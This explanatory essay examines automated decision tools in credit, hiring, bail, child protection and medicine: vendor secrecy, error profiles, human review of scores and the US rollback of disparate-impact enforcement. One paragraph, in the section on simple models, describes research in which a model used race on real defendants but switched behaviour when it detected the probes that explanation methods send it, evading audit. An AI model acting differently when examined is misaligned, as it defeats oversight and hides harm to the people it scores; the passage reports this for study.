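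Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This counts somewhat against the claim that the features caused the rejections. But most applications fail anyway, so such a comparison could miss a moderate effect. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

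A second lawsuit, against another vendor of hiring software, avoids that question. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) explains that *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether scoring applicants makes a vendor subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This US law gives people rights to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them, whether or not the reports are biased.

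## What does secrecy hide, and does accuracy require complexity?

People who sue a vendor over a score have to argue about software they cannot inspect. Outsiders may not understand a tool because the vendor refuses to show it, or because the model is too complicated for anyone to follow even with the code in hand. The model used to refuse Joan has only three inputs and four numbers, but she will never see it if the vendor calls it a trade secret. Some language models have weights that anyone can download, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the model ranked one résumé above another.

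A deployer that wants a readable model has to choose one at the start, because a judge can order a vendor to hand over a formula but can't make a huge model readable.

### Gamers and rivals

New York City does not tell families how its school admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Officials give the usual reasons for secrecy, that parents would game the system and that the details are trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg think both reasons justify secrecy less often than deployers claim.

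Research on strategic behaviour shows that gaming can be a real problem, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure makes it seriously worse only if four conditions all hold. The tool must be a loose measure of the quality it is meant to assess, people must be able to change the disclosed input, the change must be easy enough to be worth making, and it must not make them any better qualified. Suppose a charity wants to hire people committed to community service. Ten hours of volunteering is a poor measure of commitment even before the charity discloses that it looks for this, because anyone can do ten hours in a weekend. Hardly anyone would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to fake commitment.

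Secrecy sometimes does protect accuracy. Police may know that only gang members use a certain building, which makes entering it a very accurate sign of membership until the gang learns that police are watching and moves. Fraud detection probably has more cases like this than lending or bail does. The argument that disclosure would let people game the model is weak for criminal risk scores, which depend heavily on age and past arrests, because a defendant can't change either.

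The usual justification for trade secrets is that firms will not invest in a product that rivals can copy at once. This is a fair argument for a good tool sold on a competitive market, but a much weaker one when a public agency pays a vendor to build a tool, since the price can cover development costs. Secrecy also lasts longer for scoring tools than for most industries' products. A rival can buy a machine and take it apart, but a scoring tool's output is scattered among thousands of people who each see one decision, and often only the deployer has the data to build another. Patents and copyright protect some of the investment without secrecy, and courts routinely let an opponent's experts examine trade secrets under an order not to reveal them.

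### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that began with a total of six years in prison.

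Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores, because Northpointe would not reveal how it weighted the inputs. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen everything the judge had, including the report's list of 21 questions and answers, which covered his 12 previous arrests. He could have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other facts made the scores misleading.

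The Wisconsin Supreme Court voted 7–0 to uphold the use of COMPAS at sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had said he did not design it for that purpose. The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports to warn judges that the weights are secret, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin.

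People can check the answers used to calculate a COMPAS score without being able to check the score itself. In 2017, the law professor Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in one of the answers, but he couldn't show how much it had raised the score because the weights were secret. In Loomis's case, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The state said that it compared each person with others of the same sex, and Loomis said that it treated being male as a risk factor. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining COMPAS.

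Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect due process. The written warning does seem a poor substitute for the missing information, since a judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know how far to discount the score. But the case is weak evidence that secrecy lengthened anyone's sentence. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that there would have been no complaint about it if nobody had mentioned the scores.

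### What a table of errors gives away

A deployer can publish how often its tool is wrong without teaching applicants to cheat or rivals to copy it. Cofone and Strandburg's test, which builds on this point, would require every deployer of an important tool to publish its decisions and its error profile, broken down by group. If the profile looked suspicious, the deployer would have to give a good justification for it or disclose more.

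They call a decision "positive" when it benefits the person, so their "false negative", a good applicant refused, is a false positive in the usual language of risk tools. Here is an invented lender's profile in the usual language:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 702 | 198 | 900 |
| Would repay but refused | 15 | 66 | 81 |
| Would default | 78 | 22 | 100 |
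| Would default but approved | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| All mistakes | 3% | 35% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 33% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% | 19% |

Many lenders would accept mistakes in 10% of cases, but this lender refuses a third of the reliable applicants in group B, compared with one in fifty in group A. Different base rates can't explain the gap, because 10% of each group would default. The lender might say that group B has thin credit files and that better data would cost too much. Under the test, it would then have to reveal enough about its data for someone else to judge that claim. If publishing the more sensitive details would help competitors or people trying to game the system, the lender could show them to an auditor, a regulator or a court instead.

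A lopsided error profile can also be suspicious when the groups do not differ. Cofone and Strandburg think it is almost certainly worse to deny food stamps to a family that needs them than to give them to one that doesn't. An agency whose tool mostly makes the first mistake should therefore have to explain why. They also treat a missing profile as a warning. A deployer that does not know how often its tool is wrong has failed a minimum standard, and a regulator could bar it from using the tool further.

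The table is hard to fill in. Joan's bank does not know which refused applicants would have repaid, and the hospital tool that predicted cost would have looked fine if its errors had been measured against cost. Cofone and Strandburg want to measure errors against the right decision and, when nobody knows what that is, suggest carefully reviewing a sample of cases. At a minimum, they would accept estimates from the vendor's own test data. This is too lenient, because test data usually has the same faults as training data. A regulator would do better to insist on the sample review.

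### A sepsis alarm that missed most sepsis

The best-known case of outsiders finding a model's weakness late comes from medicine. Epic, a large vendor of electronic patient records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

The AUC measures how well a score ranks people. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 7 and 3, and three without it score 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The sepsis patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

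In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alarms were right. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%, while an alarm that went off at random in 18% of stays would have missed 82%.

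Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. But when Kamran and colleagues (2024) later studied the model at the same hospital and left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, it did about as well as random guessing. Some of its apparent skill had come from data on what the doctors were already doing.

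Complexity had nothing to do with this, since the model was a form of logistic regression, like the one that scored Joan. Wong and colleagues did not need the formula to find the problem, because they had the scores and knew which patients fell ill. Any hospital with a few analysts could have done the same. Secrecy made it harder to work out why the model failed, and easier for hospitals to rely on the vendor's figure.

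### Do simple models predict as well?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when data come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments, a model that people can read is often as accurate as one they can't. Vendors sometimes claim instead that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. Rudin's example, a rule based on the Broward County data, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. This rule was about as accurate as COMPAS with its 137 questions.

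Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* cites a 2014 study in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) did just as well.

The evidence extends beyond COMPAS, which may be an easy target. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 medical studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. Machine learning did better on average only in the other 137, which suggests that careless testing had inflated its results. Salganik and colleagues (2020) described a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about some 4,200 families to predict outcomes such as eviction and children's school grades. The best entries were only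 slightly more accurate than a simple model with four inputs.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from large comparisons of methods. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) compared methods on 45 tabular datasets and found that ensembles of decision trees did best, ahead of neural networks. More complexity therefore doesn't always improve accuracy, but an ensemble of hundreds of trees is also too complex for a person to follow. TabPFN, a large pretrained model published by Hollmann and colleagues (2025), outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Fuster and colleagues' flexible model also predicted mortgage defaults somewhat better than the traditional one, and even a small gain can be worth a lot to a lender with a million customers. Rudin's claim does not cover scans or free text, where complex models perform far better.

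A deployer that predicts human behaviour from tabular data should try a readable model first and show how much accuracy it would lose by using one. In criminal justice, the loss has often been close to zero.

Joan would gain a lot from a readable model, because she could work out for herself what would bring her estimated risk below the bank's threshold of 25%. With one missed payment instead of two, it would fall from 31% to 20%. Cutting her debts from 30% of her income to 20% would also be enough, as would staying in her job for another 15 months. She could plan accordingly, or notice that the bank has recorded a payment she made as missed.

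For complex models, vendors offer explanations after the fact. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a score. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody can tell Joan which group she is in. A vendor can also manipulate the explanations, because LIME and SHAP work by feeding the model slightly altered, artificial cases. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that used race to judge real defendants but ignored race when it detected an artificial case. In many of the paper's tests, the explanations did not show race as the main reason.

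*Unpacking the Black Box* draws a different lesson from such failures. Its mathematical model shows that requiring lenders to use fully transparent formulas can sacrifice accuracy, and that a regulator may do better to allow a complex model and examine the part that concerns it, such as racial disparities. An explanation of the lender's model's average behaviour will often miss that part. This approach works well for a regulator that can demand access, but it doesn't help Joan check her own refusal.

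### Equally accurate models, different refusals

There is rarely one best model. Changing the random starting point, dropping an input or choosing another method often produces a model that is just as accurate but wrong about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) found that, on the COMPAS data, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could reverse the prediction for over 17% of people.

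Suppose Joan's bank can choose between two models. Each wrongly flags 110 of the 850 applicants who would repay and misses 60 defaulters, so both are equally accurate and earn the bank $560,000.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, of 650 reliable applicants in group A | 60 (9%) | 84 (13%) |
| Wrongly flagged, of 200 reliable applicants in group B | 50 (25%) | 26 (13%) |

If the bank uses model 1, it can't defend the gap as necessary for accuracy. It chose the gap, perhaps unknowingly, by stopping at the first model that was good enough. If it switched to model 2, it would refuse another 24 reliable applicants in group A. But it has to refuse some reliable applicants with either model, and it has no business reason to prefer model 1.

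Black and colleagues (2024) propose in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that lenders, employers and landlords should have a duty to search for models that do the same job with less disparity. They argue that the vendor or deployer should do the searching because, unlike a rejected applicant, it has the data and can train another model cheaply.

The idea was tried at Upstart, an online lender that agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm found an alternative that reduced the disparity for Black applicants, but the two sides could not agree on whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable. A duty to search would need a rule for such cases. It would also need fresh data for testing, because someone who tries a thousand models will find some that look fairer by luck. And it must not reward vendors for evening out false positive rates by making predictions worse for one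 group.

### What a buyer can fix from outside

Many public bodies buy tools that they can neither inspect nor retrain, so they can change only what they do with the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much such changes can achieve. They studied an early warning system that predicts which students will not complete their programme, so that advisers can help them. Because they could not experiment on the vendor's model, they built a similar one from 168,550 student records at a college in Ontario. They then applied six published fairness fixes to its output, as if they could not inspect or retrain it.

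The table shows results for three of the six, with "flagged" meaning that the model predicted a student would not finish.

| | Domestic: flagged, of those who finished | Domestic: missed, of those who didn't | International: flagged, of those who finished | International: missed, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 8% | 44% | 2% | 56% |
| Decide close calls in favour of the smaller group | 12% | 38% | 2% | 58% |
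| Reverse predictions that a stand-in model marks as biased | 8% | 44% | 1% | 77% |
| Flag about half of each group | 37% | 16% | 50% | 9% |

The fixes in the second and third rows both wrongly assumed that the smaller group, international students, was the disadvantaged one. The model already predicted success more often for these students, and the fixes made it do so even more often. Advisers don't call students who are predicted to succeed. With the third row's fix, the system missed 77% of the international students who needed help.

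The fix in the last row brought the groups much closer together and missed far fewer students. But it flagged more than half of the college's students, when advisers could contact perhaps 8% to 25%. The other three fixes either changed little or moved errors around. One of them, which trains a separate correction for each group, did nothing for students with gender listed as unknown, because there were too few of them to learn from.

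The vendor's secrecy is only partly to blame. McConvey and colleagues narrowed the gap when they set the close-calls method to favour the group with the worse predictions instead of the smaller group, though the method still shifted errors from some students to others. A careful buyer could have made that change without access to the model. The study covers one college and uses a replica, so its exact figures may not apply to any real vendor's product.

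From outside, a buyer can still count errors by group, move the threshold, and decide whether a flag leads to an offer of help or a penalty. If the vendor's software learns from the buyer's records, as with predictive policing, the buyer can also correct those records first. But the buyer can't change the target or add a missing input. The college's records count a student who transfers elsewhere as a failure, and no adjustment to the scores will separate that student from one who is struggling. The repair that cut the hospital tool's bias by 84% needed a new target, which required the vendor's involvement. A buyer who wants a new target should ask for it before signing the contract.

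### Are people any easier to read?

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that automated tools should be compared with the organisational procedures they partly replace, rather than with one person's judgement. They point out that lending, hiring and welfare decisions seldom rest on one person's instinct, because organisations make them using written rules, several officials, files and appeals. Defenders of complex tools often reply that nobody can look inside a judge's head either, but the chapter argues that these procedures exist because people are hard to read. It quotes Strandburg's remark that officials must give reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error".

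Software can remove these protections without anyone deciding to. In one US programme that provides carers for ill people, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. An official reading the file would have seen that this was absurd, but the software had only the answer about foot problems.

This answer shows that an inscrutable tool should face at least the demands that an inscrutable official does, but not that officials meet those demands. The reasons people give may be excuses they thought of afterwards. According to the chapter, traditional rules can be obscure too, as when some housing authorities put veterans ahead of families with crushing rents and rarely explain why. Building a model at least requires its designers to name a target, which the public can debate if the deployer publishes it.

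## Does a human reviewer catch the tool's mistakes?

Human review, in which a person sees the tool's conclusion and can still change the decision, is meant to catch mistakes like the one about the amputee's feet. The Dutch benefits office and UnitedHealth both defended their tools by saying that people, not software, made the decisions. Many governments now rely on the same safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for it. Twenty are laws or bills that restrict decisions software makes alone. Fourteen, mostly about particular US risk tools, stress the official's freedom to disagree with the tool. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely.

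A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong score or by overriding a right one. Suppose a loan officer at Joan's bank reviews the 200 applicants whom the tool flags, of whom 110 would repay. If he confirms every refusal, the review changes nothing. If he approves 40 of them and chooses no better than chance, he can expect 22 to repay and 18 to default. The bank would then earn $22,000 on the good loans and lose $54,000 on the bad ones, for a net loss of $32,000. To avoid a loss, it needs at least 30 of the 40 to repay. To choose that well, the officer probably needs information about the applicants that the tool lacks. He also can't catch the 60 future defaulters whom the tool failed to flag, because he reviews only flagged applicants.

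### Deferring to a wrong score

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to defer to a machine. In the studies Green reviews, it affects experts as well as lay people and persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's work. When police in London used live facial recognition, officers judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

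Explaining the score to the reviewer may not help, because several experiments found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In another experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. A readable model may therefore help Joan check her own refusal without helping the official who reviews it. A score can also influence people who don't simply follow it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

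Green argues that requiring human review can do harm because it makes a faulty tool seem safe enough to use. His example is the Loomis ruling, which let judges see COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Judges have no reason to see a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

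Human review also gives an agency someone to blame for a tool's mistakes. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they chose to put the system into use. This seems right, because a tool that is wrong so often is safe only if its reviewers almost never miss an error.

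He wants agencies to produce evidence that people can do the reviewing, and to get public approval, before they adopt a tool. This is reasonable even if one doubts his wider conclusion that reviewers can't reliably do what these policies require. Much of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and studies of officials at work have had more varied results.

### Who got the benefit of a lenient recommendation

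Judges in Kentucky already had access to each defendant's risk level when the 2011 reform added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Money bail is an amount a defendant must pay to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, comparing these cases with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation.

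The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. That increase somewhat overstates the recommendation's effect, because some judges had ignored the risk levels until the reform made them look. In a revised paper, Albright (2025) accounts for this and estimates that the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more common in cases near the cutoff.

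The advice had a large effect even though the method of predicting risk had not changed. Albright suggests that it protected judges from blame, since a judge whose released defendant commits a crime can point to the official recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, training people to resist automation bias will not be enough, because avoiding blame gives some of them a good reason to defer.

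Judges could still set money bail when the tool recommended against it, and how often they did so depended on where they worked. The recommendation raised leniency by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. If every judge had followed the tool, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points more likely than white defendants to get money bail. Judges' discretion nearly tripled that gap, to 9.3 points.

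Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently, as Stevenson found for the reform as a whole. When Albright's analysis allowed the reform's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

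The Kentucky study shows who benefited from judges' discretion, but not whether the judges were right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines that question using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

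A judge may override a tool only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, and that alone is not a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores. They used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how the people she jailed would have behaved if released, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

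By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were re-arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than random selection would have, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

Across the whole city, the court released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of these missed court or were re-arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Per 1,000 defendants, that means 132 failures among the 830 released, and 147 if the court had released all 1,000. Releasing the other 170 would therefore have added only about 15 failures, a rate of 9%. On these rough figures, the jailed defendants were less risky on average than those the court released.

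Money bail may be part of the reason. The study counts people as detained if they could not pay, so who stayed in jail depended on wealth as well as the judge's opinion. It is harder to argue that the judges were pursuing some other worthy aim, because the law in this city required them to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes, and the results were similar when the researchers weighted each kind of failure by its cost to society. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among equally risky defendants, but they also tended to be the more accurate judges.

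The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A rule forbidding overrides would have improved most judges' decisions in this city but made the best judges' decisions worse.

### Where discretion narrowed a gap or changed nothing

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners see a child protection tool's risk score and decide which reports the agency should investigate. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues that compared the screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% when the screeners decided, and would have been 20% with the tool alone.

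A smaller gap does not prove that the screeners picked the right families. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners in this field were less likely to follow the tool when it showed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes.

Elsewhere, officials seem to have hardly reacted to the tool. Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk tool, and found that giving it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. If judges ignore a score, its mistakes can't mislead them, but the court also gains nothing from it.

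Lee and colleagues ran a larger experiment at a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants, from a model chosen at random for each applicant. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%), so chance decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower score for each of them.

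Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment rules out an effect of more than about one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one point would still raise their chances by a quarter.

The result also doesn't show that the officers were good at catching errors. They may have ignored the scores, or used them but discounted small differences, and the experiment doesn't show which. Both models were trained on the university's past decisions, so they could share a bias that switching between them would not reveal. Lee and colleagues warn against reading the study as a general endorsement of human review. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation,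 and experienced staff read every application.

In a 2025 study cited by Lee and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues found that biased hiring recommendations from language models changed the decisions of the people who received them. A recruiter with the final say may therefore adopt a model's preference for certain names instead of correcting it. Language models can also give fluent reasons for their ratings, which could make this more likely if explanations increase people's trust in bad advice.

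### What a reviewer needs

In Angelova and colleagues' study, the judges who beat the algorithm made better use of facts that it lacked. They overrode it no less often than the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Similarly, in a randomised trial of college advising at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge that the algorithm did not have. A deployer could ask reviewers to write down, with each override, which fact the tool had missed. Green notes that some agencies already require written reasons, but that researchers still need to test whether this helps.

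Finding such facts takes time. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Few of them are likely to have learned much that was not already in the tool's data. Experiments suggest that reviewers also do better if they reach a provisional decision before they see the score, but a bank or court that bought a tool to save time may not want them to work through every case first.

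A reviewer also needs enough security to disagree with the tool, because public pressure can make reviewers defer to it without noticeably improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and the rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

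Most judges get poor feedback on their overrides because they see outcomes only for the people they release. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Regular statistics on all of a judge's cases would be a better guide than one memorable case, but they would have to cover long periods. Even with more than three years of data, the researchers could not reliably rate individual judges.

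The person a decision is about often has the most private information. Narayanan considers the lack of explanations and appeals a root cause of harm from automated decisions, separate from discrimination, and finds it especially common in accusations of welfare fraud. An appeal is a weak substitute for a hearing before the decision because, as Green points out, the harm has already happened by the time of the appeal, and many people lack the knowledge or money to complain. If the bank told Joan before refusing her that it had counted two missed payments, she might be able to show that one was the bank's own error, which would give the loan officer a good reason to overrule the tool.

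## Does the law make deployers bear the cost of unfair decisions?

The welfare agency in the earlier example would stop accusing most innocent families if it had to pay 400 dollars to each one it accused. A law can impose a cost like that, but only if someone notices the mistake, can prove it and has the right to bring a claim.

It is hard for one person to notice an unfair pattern. US credit law entitles Joan to the main reasons for her refusal, so the bank may have to tell her that she missed two payments. But she has no right to learn how many other reliable applicants the bank refused, or whether most of them were women. For about fifty years, the main US legal tool against such patterns has been disparate impact, the idea that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification.

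### Proving discrimination without proving intent

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because the requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The Justice Department now opposes the way regulators have applied it, but *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the same three steps that courts use.

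Suppose an employer's screening tool advances 30% of men (120 of 400) and 20% of women (60 of 300), so the women's rate is 0.67 times the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a disparity. The women must also show that the gap was caused by the tool rather than, for instance, by the recruiter who read the files afterwards.

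The employer then has to show that the tool is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", perhaps with evidence that people with higher scores do better work. If the employer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that it refuses to use an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. For example, a second version of the tool might advance 108 men and 72 women who do the job as well as those the first version advances, making the ratio 0.89.

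This suits models because a model has no motives, and its designers may never have thought about sex or race. The hospital tool that predicted cost could disadvantage Black patients without its vendor wishing them any harm. A tool also applies one rule to everybody and stores the results, which makes a disparity easier to trace than it would be among forty managers. The alternative in the last step is often a model that the vendor could train in an afternoon, which is why Black and colleagues want a duty to search for one. But plaintiffs carry the burden in two of the three steps, and the deployer or vendor holds most of the data they need. More than three years after Mobley sued Workday, the two sides are still arguing about what the data can show.

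### The federal government withdraws

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible" and to make enforcing it a low priority.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acted on this in lending by changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation used to warn lenders that a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effects, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted this warning. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has covered neutral criteria only if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to help or hurt a group. Joan's bank would still break the law if it scored applicants by postcode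 to keep out Black customers. But on the bureau's reading, it would not break the law if its software gave postcodes a large weight because they predicted default, no matter how many reliable Black applicants it refused.

The bureau's main argument is that Title VII and the Fair Housing Act contain phrases about the effects of a practice, such as "otherwise adversely affect", while the credit law only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. Opponents reply that congressional reports from 1976 named *Griggs* as a guide to the credit law, and that agencies and lower courts have long read the law as covering effects. Most of the about 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement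 Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The office did not reject disparate impact altogether. It would keep the three steps as a way to uncover hidden intent, and make each of them easier for employers:

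| Step | Who must prove it under Title VII | How the office reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The applicant | The applicant must rule out outside factors and the employer's other practices, starting with the first complaint |
| The practice is job related and necessary | The employer | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful, and courts should presume that it is job related |
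| An equally effective, less harmful practice exists | The applicant | The applicant needs specific evidence of one |

The second row would matter most for screening tools. The office would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices "with no plausible job-relatedness". This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, since it is plausible that people who finished high school make better workers. It also seems to undo part of the 1991 law, in which Congress deliberately put the burden of proving job-relatedness on employers. The office also calls the EEOC's rules on validation studies unlawful, although those rules gave employers a legal reason to ask vendors whether a tool predicts job performance.

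The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on 7 August 2026 with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which announces that the agency will no longer bring disparate impact claims "in any context". Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the vote was 2–0 and that the commission also dropped compliance duties from three earlier settlements. In 2025, the FTC had already withdrawn a discrimination charge against Asbury, a chain of car dealers, because it had no evidence of intent and the executive order ruled out any other basis.

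None of this repeals a statute. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that job applicants can still sue employers under Title VII. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, but that act does not cover the car loan Joan wants. She would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the credit law, or rely on her state for protection.

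On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts asked a federal court there to overturn the new Regulation B. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) quotes their lawyers' argument that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new and disguised forms in products that use AI. This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

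### Does liability prevent discrimination or cause it?

The administration's strongest reason is that fear of a lawsuit over unequal results can give companies an incentive to choose people by race to even them out. The usual example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Firefighters who had done well lost their chance of promotion, sued, and won. The FTC adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so regulators can pick whom to accuse.

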